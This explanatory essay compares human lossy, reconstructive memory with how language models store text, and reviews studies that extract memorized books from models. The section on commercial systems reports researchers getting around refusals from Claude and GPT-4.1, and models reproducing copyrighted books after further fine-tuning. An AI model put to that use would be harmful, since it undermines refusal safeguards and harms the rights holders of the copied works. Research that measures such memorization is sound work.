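# Whether human-like lossy memory would make AI systems safer or less trustworthy

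## How people remember, and where an AI system keeps its memories

Human memory is lossy, which means that it loses information and the original can't be fully restored from what remains. People who read a newspaper article at breakfast can usually summarize it at dinner, but they can hardly ever repeat its sentences. Memory is also reconstructive, which means that people recall an event or a text by rebuilding it from fragments, general knowledge and the cues available at the time. Language models, the AI systems that write by predicting the next piece of text, also lose most of their training text, but they reproduce some of it word for word, at lengths few people could match.

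Developers have some choice about how much an AI system retains, and it is an open question whether they should make such systems forget more in the way people do. A system that holds less gives an attacker less to pull out. It may also fill the holes in its memory with plausible falsehoods, or lose an instruction or a piece of evidence that someone needs later. Any answer requires a definite idea of what human forgetting is like, and psychologists have a good deal to offer here. They have long suspected that losing things and misremembering them are related. Daniel Schacter (1999) reviewed the two together and sorted the failings of memory into seven kinds, three of them forms of forgetting and three of them forms of distortion. (The seventh is the memory that will not go away.)

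### Retold stories and missing words

The experimental study of forgetting began in the 1880s with Hermann Ebbinghaus. Testing only himself, he learned lists of nonsense syllables such as SEH and RUP and measured how much work he saved when he relearned them later. Most of the loss came within the first twenty minutes, and after that it slowed. Wagoner (2015), in *Qualitative Experiments in Psychology*, describes how the Cambridge psychologist Frederic Bartlett came to think that nonsense syllables were the wrong material. Ebbinghaus had tried to remove meaning from what he learned, but Bartlett believed that people remember largely through meaning.

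Bartlett ran his early experiments on how people remember stories between 1913 and 1916, and published them at length in his 1932 book *Remembering*. Students, colleagues and other Cambridge residents read a short Native American tale, "The War of the Ghosts", twice at their normal speed. They wrote it out from memory about fifteen minutes later, and again at longer and longer intervals, in one case after ten years. Bartlett wanted to see what educated English readers would do with a story whose events had no obvious order to them. In the story, two young men are hunting seals when warriors in a canoe invite them to join a raid, and one goes. During the fight he hears a warrior say he has been wounded, though he feels nothing, and he concludes that his companions are ghosts. He goes home and tells everyone what happened. At sunrise something black comes out of his mouth, and he dies.

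Accurate reproductions were rare, and the versions grew shorter and more ordinary. Seal hunting turned into fishing, and by the second reproduction over half the subjects had turned the canoes into boats. The place names changed and then dropped out, though one subject in twenty still remembered them after ten years. Subjects either dropped whatever seemed strange or explained it. One participant, puzzled by the ghosts, decided that "Ghosts" must be the name of a clan, which made the story easier to follow. Bartlett noticed that people often first gave these explanations when telling him about their first attempt, outside the written version. In later versions the explanation replaced the original detail, and people remembered their own interpretation as part of the story.

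One reproduction, written 20 hours after the reading and available on DePaul University's *War of the Ghosts* page, shows how smoothly an inaccurate version could read. In it, the young man who stays at home declines "on the ground of family ties", and the arrows are in "the boat". In the battle "some one was injured", and a cry goes up that the enemy are ghosts. In the original, the ghosts are the hero's companions and the wounded man is the hero, so the writer has lost the point on which the ending depends. Yet a reader who had only this version could not tell which lines the writer remembered and which the writer supplied.

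Bartlett also passed the story from person to person, each one reading and then reproducing the previous person's version. In one chain, the black something first became a "black thing" that rushed from the man's mouth, and some steps later it became his soul, which "fled black from his mouth". In a later version his spirit left the world, and in the last he simply died. Each change was small and made the story a little more sensible to the next reader.

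Bartlett disliked statistics and gave few counts, relying instead on selected reproductions, which he printed in full. Wagoner quotes the later critics Walter Kintsch, who thought this the weakest side of the book, and Henry Roediger, who could not find one true experiment in it. Several attempts at partial replication also failed. Bergman and Roediger (1999) succeeded in *Can Bartlett's repeated reproduction experiments be replicated?*, following the original procedure closely and testing people after 15 minutes, after a week and, for those they could still reach, after six months. Their subjects forgot more of the story as time went on, and a growing share of what they produced was distorted. At the long delays they also added new statements. The pattern therefore looks sound, though the ghost story is an extreme case. A well-worn urban legend survives a chain of five retellings better,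 and people recall more accurately for a strict audience than for a lenient one. Bartlett himself thought literal recall was possible, but only under special conditions.

In 1995 Roediger and Kathleen McDermott measured the effect in the laboratory, without a long delay or an exotic story. Their subjects heard lists of words such as *bed*, *rest* and *awake*, all associated with *sleep*, which was not on the list. In the first experiment, with lists of 12 words, people who recalled the list straight afterwards included the missing word 40% of the time. In the second, with more lists, each of 15 words, the figure was 55%, and on a later recognition test the subjects accepted the missing words about as often as the real ones.

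The rate varies widely with the material. Stadler, Roediger and McDermott tested 36 lists designed to produce the error in *Norms for word lists that create false memories* and found large differences between them. On the strongest lists, 60% or more of the subjects recalled the missing word. *Bartlett revisited* compared one person's repeated recall with recall passed along a chain of people. Recall of the studied words held steady when the same person repeated the task, but fell markedly along the chain. Recall of words that nobody had studied held steady in both conditions, so those words made up a growing share of what was recalled along the chain.

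### What a question can add

In the word lists, the false item comes from the subject's own knowledge, but it can also come from outside, after the event. Bartlett had seen signs of this when he showed 20 people five pictures of military men and then asked about features that a given face did not have. People wrongly added details from their general idea of a soldier's face about twice as often as details from the other faces.

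Elizabeth Loftus studied how outside influences change what people remember. Loftus and Palmer (1974), in *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*, showed 45 students seven short films of traffic accidents and asked how fast the cars had been going. Only the verb in the question varied, with nine students for each verb. Students who read that the cars "smashed" into each other gave a mean estimate of 40.8 miles per hour, compared with 34.0 for "hit" and 31.8 for "contacted". The actual speed had much less influence. For four staged crashes at 20, 30, 40 and 40 miles per hour, the mean estimates were 37.7, 36.2, 39.7 and 36.1.

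The verb may influence the answer of a student who hesitates between 30 and 40 without changing the student's memory of the film. Loftus and Palmer therefore ran a second experiment, in which 150 students watched a film with a four-second collision. Fifty were then asked the speed question with "smashed", fifty were asked it with "hit", and fifty were not asked about speed. A week later, all of them were asked whether they had seen any broken glass. There was none in the film, but 16 of the "smashed" group reported seeing it, compared with 7 of the "hit" group and 6 of those who had not been asked about speed. "Smashed" had roughly doubled the number of people who remembered a detail that would fit a worse accident, though 34 of the 50 in that group correctly said they had seen no glass.

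A later series of experiments made people choose between what they had seen and what had been suggested to them. Loftus, Miller and Burns (1978), in *Semantic Integration of Verbal Information into a Visual Memory*, showed 195 students thirty slides in which a red Datsun knocks down a pedestrian. About half the students saw the car stopped at a stop sign, and the rest saw it at a yield sign. The students then filled in a questionnaire. Question 17 was whether another car had passed the Datsun while it was stopped at the sign, and for 100 of the students it named the wrong sign. After twenty minutes of unrelated reading, everyone saw both slides side by side and tried to pick the one they had seen before. Students whose question had named the right sign chose correctly 75% of the time. The misled students did so 41% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing.

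Loftus and colleagues left open two possibilities for what happened to the memory of the real sign. The suggestion may have replaced it, or may have formed a stronger memory beside it that suppressed the original until it was practically inaccessible. The difference hardly matters for a witness in court, but it matters a good deal to anyone who hopes that forgotten information can't be recovered, because a suppressed memory still exists.

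### Gist, wording and source

Charles Brainerd and Valerie Reyna proposed fuzzy-trace theory, now one of the standard explanations of such errors. They argued that people form two memory traces of an experience at the same time: a verbatim trace, which holds its exact form, such as the words on the page or the shape of the sign, and a gist trace, which holds what it meant to them. The gist trace lasts longer, but on this view it is more than what remains after people forget the exact wording.

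According to the theory, the gist of the word list, something like "words about sleep", supports *sleep*, which was not on the list, as well as it supports *bed*, which was. People can tell the two apart only with a verbatim trace. For example, a subject who still remembers the sound of the list may notice that *sleep* was not in it. When verbatim traces fade, people lose their means of rejecting the false word but keep their reason for accepting it. Forgetting therefore removes evidence against false details as well as removing true ones.

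The traffic-sign experiments fit this account fairly well. In one of them, with 648 students, Loftus and colleagues varied the delay between the slides and the test. Students who had read nothing about any sign were up to 87% correct immediately after the slides, but were guessing within two days. A misleading question did more harm just before the final test, when the memory of the slide was weak, than right after the slides. This is what one would expect if suggestions work best once the original memory has faded, although the later question may also have done more harm because students had read it more recently.

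A second line of work concerns where a memory came from. *Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) sets out a framework for how people judge whether they saw something, heard it from someone, inferred it or imagined it. In this framework, people work out the origin from what the memory is like, usually quickly and without noticing, because memories carry no label of origin. A memory with plenty of sight, sound and place in it is more likely to come from an event than one that mostly contains the person's own train of thought. An encyclopedia entry, also called *Source Monitoring*, gives the example of someone trying to decide whether they took their medication this morning or only thought about taking it. Both leave behind a memory of the pill, and the wrong answer means a missed dose or a double one.

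According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Presidential Column*, influences on errors about where a memory came from include how similar the possible sources are, what the person already associates with the material, and how strict a standard they apply while remembering. Judging the source also depends on particular parts of the brain. Some patients with frontal lobe damage confabulate, meaning they fill a gap in memory with invented content and do not notice the gap.

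Healthy people can lose track of the source too, as Loftus and colleagues found when they tested whether misled students had remembered the real sign but chosen the other one to please the experimenter. After the test, the researchers told 90 new subjects what the study was about and asked them which sign they had seen and which sign, if any, the questionnaire had mentioned. Seventeen people had read the wrong sign and then chosen the wrong slide. If they had only been trying to please the experimenter, they could now have said so, but only two of them (12%) got both answers right. Guessing among the six possible combinations of answers would have produced about 17%. Even among the misled subjects who had chosen the correct slide, only 31% could say which sign came from where. The numbers are small, but they give little support to the idea that the subjects were trying to please the experimenter.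 Loftus and Palmer had already written of their own experiment that once the film and the question have merged, all that people have "is one 'memory.'"

### Weights, context window and external store

An AI system that runs on a language model can hold information in three places. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, often many billions of them, and they hold whatever the model learned from its training data. The context window is the text the model can read directly while it produces an answer, including the conversation so far, any documents the user has added and the developer's instructions. An external store is anything outside the model, such as files, notes or a database, that the model can search or that software can place in its context.

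Suppose a patient tells a clinic's AI assistant that she is allergic to penicillin. During the conversation, her sentence stays in the context window exactly as she typed it. It is lost when the conversation ends unless the assistant has saved a note to an external store, which it can retrieve in a later conversation. The sentence gets into the weights only if someone later trains a model on the transcript, and there it mixes with everything else the model has learned. The clinic can delete the note in a second, but nobody can simply delete one sentence from the weights. Forgetting therefore means something different in each place and can do different harm. The patient is in danger if the note loses the word "penicillin", but the model is no worse if its weights never held her sentence.

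The best-known comparison with human memory covers two of the three. In the 2025 interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that what a model has in its weights is a "hazy recollection" of its training documents, like a person's memory of something they read a year ago. He said that what it has in its context window is more like working memory, the few things a person has in mind at a given moment. In his example, a model that answers questions about a book from its weights will often get things roughly right, but its answers improve a great deal when it is given the full chapter to read.

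Patel calculated the difference in storage for Llama 3, an open model from Meta. One version has 70 billion weights and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). At 16 bits per weight, that is roughly 0.07 bits of storage for each token of training text. For each token in its context window, the same model stores about 320 kilobytes of intermediate results while it works, which is around 35 million times as much.

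The ratio should be read with care, because it compares storage space, not information. Llama 3 picks its tokens from a vocabulary of about 128,000, so a token can carry at most 17 bits, however much space the model uses to process it. The weights must still be a lossy record of the training text, because they have only 0.07 bits per token and even well-compressed English takes a few. But 0.07 is an average, so the model could hold some passages complete and retain almost nothing of others.

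Karpathy's comparison first fails on verbatim recall, and both speakers knew it. Patel remarked that models can continue a Wikipedia page word for word. Karpathy added that a model can learn to recite a string of random characters after training on it once or twice, which no human reader could do. A person's memory of last year's reading is more or less hazy throughout, whereas a model's recall from its weights is hazy for most text and sharp for some, and a user cannot tell from outside which is which.

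Working memory is also an imperfect match for the context window. Ebbinghaus could repeat about seven syllables right after seeing them, while context windows now hold hundreds of thousands of tokens or more, all stored exactly. A desk covered with open documents is a closer comparison. But a model doesn't necessarily make good use of everything in its context. DeChant (2025), in *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied*, noted that the models of the time did worse when their contexts became very long.

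People and language models differ most in how information moves between short-term and lasting memory. Karpathy pointed out that people seem to move the day's experience into lasting memory while they sleep, and that language models had no equivalent, because each new conversation starts from the same weights and an empty context window. Human memories also keep changing after they are stored. DeChant explains that recalling an event appears to make the memory of it unstable for a while, and the brain then has to stabilize it again. A leading question of the kind Loftus used may well sway a model's answers within one conversation, but it does not change the model's weights, so the next user starts from the same ones.

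Karpathy's pair leaves out the external store, whose closest human counterpart is a notebook. The store matters most for agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by taking actions on a computer or in the world. DeChant doubted that an agent could keep its whole history in the context window. Rereading everything before each action would be very inefficient, and an agent that runs for years will outgrow any window. So developers have the agent save records and fetch the relevant ones when it needs them. These records supply episodic memory, which the weights mostly lack. Psychologists distinguish episodic memory, for events in one's own life, such as a trip to Paris, from semantic memory, for facts, such as that Paris is the capital of France. Language models get a great deal of semantic memory from their training, but an agent can retrieve what it did last Tuesday only from its context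 or its store.

A memory store, like a notebook, keeps exactly what was written in it. It can still fail its user if a search misses the right note or if the note was wrong to begin with. Wrong notes reintroduce human-like errors. If an agent writes down a mistaken account of a conversation and discards the conversation, it will later read the mistake as a record. Bartlett's subjects did something similar when they remembered their explanation of the ghosts but forgot the ghosts themselves. The same risk arises in compaction, when an agent replaces its long working history with a shorter summary and continues from that.

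### Four features of human-like forgetting

"Human-like lossy memory" here means memory with four features. First, details fade, as the names in Bartlett's story did. Second, the gist stays, and most of his subjects still recalled a journey, a fight and a death. Third, the person rebuilds missing parts during recall, producing a complete account rather than a list of fragments. Fourth, the rebuilt parts feel much like the retained ones to the person remembering, as the unlisted word *sleep* feels much like the listed word *bed*.

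The four features occur together in people, but they are separable. A log file that drops its oldest lines when it is full loses detail without keeping the gist. A good abstract of a paper keeps the gist, and readers can use it without reconstructing the missing pages. Scholars who publish a damaged inscription reconstruct the missing words, often from very little, but print them in square brackets so that readers can tell which words are on the stone and which the scholar supplied. This practice, which has served historians well, is reconstruction without the fourth feature.

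An engineer could in principle choose which of the four properties to give each of the three places. The context window has none of them as long as its contents fit. A plain database has none either, unless someone decides to store summaries in place of originals. The weights already have the first three to a fair degree, as Karpathy's example of the half-remembered book suggests, though they also hold some text word for word, which human memory mostly doesn't. They have the fourth if the model carries a usable signal of the difference between what it learned and what it is making up, which experiments would need to test.

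### The two arguments

The dispute over whether AI systems should forget as people do comes down to two arguments. One is that forgetting would make a system safer, mainly in the sense that outsiders could get less out of it. The other is that forgetting would make it less trustworthy, meaning that people could rely less on what it tells them. Both could be true of the same system, and someone who accepted both would still have to decide which matters more for the job at hand.

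The case for forgetting draws on the first two features, fading detail and lasting gist. The main risk it addresses is extraction, which means getting a model to output memorized training data, such as a person's address or a page of a copyrighted book.

1. What a system has not kept, nobody can extract from it.
2. For most uses the gist is enough.
3. So forgetting the detail makes a system safer, at little cost to its users.

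The case against draws on the other two, rebuilding and the missing marks.

1. Forgetting leaves gaps.
2. A reconstructive system fills the gaps with whatever seems likely.
3. Neither the system nor its users can tell which parts it filled in.
4. So forgetting makes a system less trustworthy.

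## What language models store word for word

The case for forgetting depends on the premise that nobody can extract what a system has not kept. Anyone with access to a notebook or a context window can read what it holds. A model's weights are harder to check because they are only numbers, so researchers mostly have to infer what the model has stored from what it writes.

In *The Files are in the Computer*, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) tried to settle what "memorization" means because lawyers and computer scientists were misunderstanding each other. By their definition, a model has memorized a piece of training data if someone could reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that piece from the model. Being able to summarize a novel does not show that a model has memorized it, because a summary is not a near-exact copy. Reproducing a four-word phrase from the novel does not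 show this either, because the phrase is not a substantial portion.

They distinguished this from the ways a copy can come out. In extraction, a user deliberately gets the model to produce a near-exact copy. In regurgitation, the model produces one whatever the user intended, as when someone asks for a bedtime story and gets a page of a published one. Reconstruction means getting the copy out by any method, including those that don't involve the model generating text.

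On this account, memorization happens during training, before anyone types a prompt. People disputed this after the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. The *Times* showed that GPT-4, when given part of an article about New York taxis, reproduced the next several paragraphs almost word for word. OpenAI called this misuse of its product. The economist Tyler Cowen joked that anyone could find the day's lead article on a toothpick by measuring it precisely enough and translating the result into English. But the measuring instructions would have to contain the whole article, and the *Times* had supplied only the text before the passage that GPT-4 reproduced.

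Where the *Times* had written "fund priorities", GPT-4 wrote "fund key initiatives", and it left out a sentence about the $855 million the city had made. Such changes keep the gist but lose the wording, as Bartlett's subjects did when they turned canoes into boats. Here, though, the few changes are scattered through text that otherwise matches the original word for word.

### The fifty-token test

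The standard test of memorization uses a passage of 100 tokens from the training data. A researcher gives the model the first 50 tokens and has it continue, always choosing the most probable next token. If the output matches the remaining 50 tokens exactly, the passage counts as extracted. In *How much more extraction risk do we find when we count near-verbatim cases*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues describe 50 tokens as the shortest output that researchers tend to accept as valid evidence.

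The test takes little computation but is crude, because it checks only whether the model's most likely continuation matches the original exactly. In one example, Llama 1 13B, an early open model from Meta, failed on the sentence about Tom and Daisy as "careless people" in *The Great Gatsby* because its most likely continuation ended with an ellipsis instead of a period. In ordinary use, however, software usually picks each token partly at random, favoring the likelier ones, and the model then produces the exact passage 14% of the time.

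A probabilistic version of the test measures this chance directly. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the chance of the whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its 50 tokens:

p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

The probability that a model reproduces a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it falls quickly with length. If each token in a 50-token passage has a probability of 0.99, the passage comes out about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605). If each has a probability of 0.9, it comes out about 0.5% of the time. A long passage therefore has a noticeable chance of coming out only if the model is nearly certain at almost every step. Researchers don't need to generate thousands of answers to find this probability. They run the model once over all 100 tokens, prompt included, and read off the probability it gave to each.

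Someone trying to extract a passage can also ask more than once. If the passage has probability p of appearing in each independent try, the chance that it appears at least once in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A passage with a 0.1% chance per try has about a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 tries, and about a 95% chance in 3,000. But a person who doesn't have the original will not know which answer matches it.

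A model may also produce a correct continuation by guessing. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, argued that output alone does not prove memorization, since a model can add two numbers correctly without having seen that sum. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, took up the objection with their own example. A published method of searching for prompts had drawn a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky out of the model Llama 2 13B, but the same method also drew out a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after Meta had trained the model.

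They propose also running every test on similar text that the model cannot have seen. They tested OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training data is public, on Wikipedia passages from before its training cutoff and passages from articles dated after it. When the model had to supply only 10 tokens, it reproduced 7.5% of the older passages and about 1.8% of the newer ones, so roughly a quarter of what looked like memorization could have been guesswork. With 50 tokens, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the 0.04% came from a single passage that turned out not to be truly new, so guessing explains almost none of the longer matches.

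### Two hundred books

These rates are low, and companies defending copyright suits have cited such averages to argue that memorization is a rare bug. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025; presented at COLM 2026) examines individual books instead. The researchers tested 14 models whose weights anyone can download on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000. They drew half of the books at random and chose the rest, including popular titles and works by authors who were suing Meta.

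The researchers moved a 100-token window through each book, ten characters at a time, and calculated the chance that the model would complete each passage. They counted a passage as extracted if the chance was at least 0.1%. A book's coverage is the share of its text that falls inside at least one extracted passage.

Llama 3.1 70B had an extraction rate of about 0.6% for random passages from Books3, but it had memorized nearly all of *1984* and *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The table shows how much of *Harry Potter* and of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the plaintiffs, three models could reproduce at stricter thresholds.

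| Model | Book | At least 1% per try | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

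Most of the books resembled *Sandman Slim*. Large models generally held more than small ones, but models of similar size also differed. Llama 3.1 70B had a coverage of about 49% for *The Alchemist*, while two models of similar size, from DeepSeek and Alibaba, had about 4% and 6%. Neither company has disclosed whether it trained on Books3. Among Llama models of similar size, newer ones usually held more of a given book than older ones.

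The figures also depend on the cue, the opening text given to the model. With a 50-token cue, Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, but with 800 tokens it could reproduce nearly 80%. Damaging the cue reduces recall. In *Beyond Frequency*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) inserted, deleted, swapped or replaced tokens in the cues they gave to Pythia models. Overlap with the true continuation fell by 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 for memorized passages, and by only 0.01 for other passages, which had little overlap to begin with. A low score on the standard test may therefore mean that the cue was too poor, though some stretches of text could not be reproduced however long the cue was.

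In the most extreme case, Cooper and colleagues got Llama 3.1 70B to produce a near-exact copy of a 304-page *Harry Potter* book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. They gave the model the words "Mr. and Mrs. D" from the opening line, then fed its own output back to it, 50 tokens at a time. They used beam search, which follows several likely continuations at once and settles on the best. Their only other help was to supply the next chapter heading when the model would otherwise have stopped.

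The errors were mostly in spacing, capitalization and italics, with an occasional one-line paragraph missing. The model never saw the real book after those first words, so it had only its own earlier output to go on, much like someone in Bartlett's chain who had only an earlier retelling. Bartlett's story became unrecognizable after a few retellings, but the model's text hardly changed over a whole novel.

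Requiring an exact match leaves out much of what a reader would call copying. In a follow-up, *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) allowed up to five token edits in each 50-token passage. For OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia, the standard test found 0.61% of passages extractable, the exact probabilistic version found 1.42%, and the near-verbatim version found 2.57%, about four times the standard figure.

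For *The Great Gatsby*, 1,606 overlapping passages counted as extractable from Llama 2 70B only when small edits were allowed. A typical edit was a space after a dash. Under the researchers' sampling rule, the model could not reproduce 1,289 of these passages exactly. The true numbers are probably higher, because the method gives only a lower limit.

### Memorized text that never comes out

Some text leaves a clear mark in a model's weights but is still practically impossible to extract. Cooper and colleagues (2026) showed this by comparing Dan Brown's *The Da Vinci Code* with a later Brown book that Llama 3.1 70B could not have seen. After removing quotations from older works, they took the probability of the later book's most predictable passage, about 10⁻²¹, as the limit of what good guessing can do. Passages that made up 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* had higher probabilities.

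A passage at that limit would need about 3 × 10²¹ tries for a 95% chance of appearing once. At a thousand tries per second, this would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Within a more realistic 100,000 tries, only 12.3% of the book would come out word for word, or 18.7% with small edits allowed. Cooper and colleagues therefore propose calling text "extractably memorized" only if the model gives it a higher probability than guessing would explain and can produce it within a realistic number of tries.

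A model's failure to produce a text doesn't show that the text is gone. Similarly, the misled witnesses in the traffic-sign experiments may have had their memory of the real sign suppressed rather than lost. The number of tries needed to extract a text also depends on the method. In their study of books, Cooper and colleagues noted that beam search can often produce a near-exact version of a passage in a single attempt, when ordinary sampling would produce it about once in a thousand attempts.

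### Commercial systems

The book studies used models that only continue a text. Commercial chatbots are also trained to refuse some requests, and they often have filters. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them in August and September 2025. The most successful runs recovered 95.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Gemini and Grok continued the book when asked. The researchers first had to get around refusals from Claude and GPT-4.1, and GPT-4.1 refused again after the first chapter.

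These numbers are not a ranking of the four systems, because each comes from one run with different settings. They are also not typical. Ahmed and colleagues tried eleven books still in copyright, and most of their experiments recovered 10% or less. The companies have since released newer models, whose figures may be quite different.

Still, a model that refuses to recite a book can have it stored. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) found a similar result with a different method, using GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1. All three refused to give long excerpts from copyrighted books when asked directly, but they reproduced text from such books word for word after further training on other books. Testing these models only with direct requests would have underestimated how much they had memorized.

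### How much room the weights have

Patel calculates that Llama 3's weights have only about 0.07 bits for each token of training text, so it is not obvious how such a model could store whole novels. The usable capacity may be even lower, because the calculation counts all 16 bits that each weight takes up on disk, and training may not be able to fill them all with information about the text.

Morris and colleagues measured how much a language model can store. They trained small models on random sequences of tokens, which have no grammar or facts behind them, so a model could predict a sequence only by storing it. Writing down such a sequence takes a known number of bits. It takes fewer with the help of a model that has stored part of the sequence, and the difference is the amount the model has stored. As the researchers added more sequences, the total rose until it levelled off at about 3.6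 bits per weight. Doubling the size of each weight from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

With 3.6 bits per weight, the sum becomes:

70 billion weights × 3.6 bits = 252 billion bits

252 billion bits ÷ 15 trillion tokens ≈ 0.017 bits per token

That is about one bit for every 60 tokens. This estimate is rough because the models for which Morris and colleagues list capacities had fewer than 7 million weights, about a ten-thousandth of the size assumed here. Other measurements are lower. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate by Allen-Zhu and Li of about 2 bits of factual knowledge per weight. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used random data, as Morris and colleagues did, and found about 0.8 bits per weight, which would be about one bit for every 250 tokens.

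The weights therefore store almost no information specific to the average passage. Morris and colleagues reached the same conclusion from experiments with real text. The amount stored about particular passages rose until the model reached its storage capacity, then fell as the model relied more on general patterns. They predict that nobody can reliably tell whether an average passage was in the training data of most modern models.

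But a novel is tiny compared with the training text. *The Great Gatsby* has about 271,000 characters, or about 68,000 tokens at four characters per token. If a model that already predicts English well needs three more bits per token to store the exact wording, the book takes up about 200,000 bits. A model with a capacity of 252 billion bits could hold more than a million such books if it held nothing else. The whole training text would need 45 trillion bits at the same rate, so the model has room for roughly half a percent of it word for word. A model that retains some texts much better than others could therefore keep *Harry Potter* complete while losing nearly everything else.

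They are uneven largely because of repetition. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average prediction error over all the text. A passage that occurs a thousand times counts a thousand times in that average, though it takes no more room to store than a passage that occurs once. In the study of 200 books, the seven largest models, which came from several companies, had all memorized the same two regions of *Beloved*, and both contain famous quotations that many websites repeat. Phi 4, a model that Microsoft did not train on whole copyrighted books, could still reproduce the parts of one such book that quoted the King James Bible and a well-known speech by Barack Obama. (Developers can remove duplicates before training, which is one of several ways to reduce memorization.)

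### The trouble with "compression"

People often describe what training does to a text as lossy compression, the technique used to make JPEG photographs and MP3 music files. In a lawsuit by authors against Anthropic, the plaintiffs' side used the comparison to argue that a model merely repeats its training data. The copyright scholar Matthew Sag, in *The Fallacy of Compression*, finds the term technically accurate but thoroughly misleading. Computer scientists use it for any compact representation that captures the patterns in some data, and Morris and colleagues measured memorization this way. Most other people think of a file that looks or sounds the same as the original.

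A language model can store one book almost in full and hardly a sentence of another. An MP3 encoder, by contrast, discards the same kinds of sound from every recording, by rules its designers chose in advance, and the listener still hears the whole song. Sag accepts that repeated copies make memorization more likely and that it can matter when a text appears in training, but says that nobody can predict beyond such generalities which works a model will retain. Proof that a model has stored one book is therefore poor evidence that it has stored another.

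It is still disputed whether weights that can reproduce a work contain a legal "copy" of it. Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that a model is a copy, in the sense used by copyright law, of whatever it has memorized. In November 2025 a court in Munich found that ChatGPT incorporated copies of song lyrics, while the High Court in London found that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not a copy of the photographs used to train it. American courts had not faced the question when Lemley and Cooper reviewed it in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026). They expect judges to find a copy only where the work is easy to extract, which they consider unsatisfying as policy. (Lemley has represented AI companies in some of these cases.) By that standard Llama 3.1 70B probably contains a copy of *Harry Potter*, but most of what it has memorized of *The Da Vinci Code* might not count.

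### How people and models get things wrong

Models also differ from people in how much they remember of text they have just read, which is still in the context window. In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) gave ten memory tasks to 50 people and nine models. One task was to repeat increasingly long strings of digits. People averaged 6.88 digits, while every model repeated strings of up to twenty digits without a mistake.

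The researchers wanted models that forget as people do, for example to stand in for students in tests of a teaching program. Telling the models to act like human participants made no difference to their digit scores. Also reminding them that people have limited memories and make mistakes helped in a few cases. Such instructions brought most models clearly closer to people only when the task was to retell a short story, much like Bartlett's task. But the score there measured overall similarity to the original, so it shows little about which details the models changed.

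Even when models made mistakes, their mistakes differed from people's. Of the wrong answers that models gave after the reminder, 87% had the right number of digits, compared with 55% for people. Models typically repeated the whole string with one or two digits changed in the middle. One returned all eleven digits but changed the fifth from 0 to 8. After one wrong digit, people got the next one wrong 71% of the time, compared with 56% for models. These differences are perhaps not surprising, because the models still had the digits in their context and were only imitating someone who had forgotten them.

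Wang and colleagues also built a version that actually lost information. The model could write at most four short notes while it read, and then had to answer from the notes alone. This brought its scores closer to human ones on many of the tasks, especially the digit strings, but its errors were again unlike people's. The model often cut a string short, giving the first five digits of eight, and after one wrong digit it got the next one wrong 94% of the time. A limit on how much a system can hold evidently does not determine how it will fail. The type of error matters to people who rely on the answer, because someone expecting an eight-digit code will notice if only five digits arrive but has no reason to doubt a full code with one wrong digit.

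## Whether forgetting the wording costs a model its ability

The case for forgetting assumes that the gist is enough for most uses, but that depends on what a model loses along with the detail. A model trained on a botany book could forget the book's sentences about moonwort, a small fern. It could also forget that moonwort is a fern, or lose the ability to tell from a description whether a plant is a fern. Nearly all users would notice the loss of that ability, while few would miss the sentences. The fact about moonwort matters to the few people who ask about it, because they want the right answer. An argument that justifies forgetting wording can therefore fail to justify forgetting rare facts.

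### Why forgetting might help

John Anderson and Lael Schooler (1991), in *Reflections of the Environment in Memory*, argued that human forgetting suits the world people live in. They tracked how often words recurred in *New York Times* headlines and in parents' speech to small children, and how often the same people sent Anderson email. The longer ago something had last come up, the less likely it was to come up again. The chance fell steeply at first and then slowly, much as Ebbinghaus's memory for syllables did. On this view, a memory that fades on the same schedule keeps the information a person will probably need easy to recall.

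In *The Persistence and Transience of Memory*, Blake Richards and Paul Frankland (2017) took the purpose of memory to be making good decisions. Forgetting helps by clearing out information that is no longer true and by protecting against overfitting, the machine learning term for fitting the quirks of past cases so closely that predictions about new ones get worse. The philosopher Kourken Michaelian argued in *The Epistemology of Forgetting* (2011) that forgetting can even make someone a better knower, because a memory full of useless records would be worse at supplying the useful ones.

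These arguments are about people and apply only partly to AI systems. Anderson and Schooler's argument depends on what one person is likely to need. Someone who has not thought about moonwort for ten years can probably forget it without harm, but a model that answers millions of people will eventually be asked about it.

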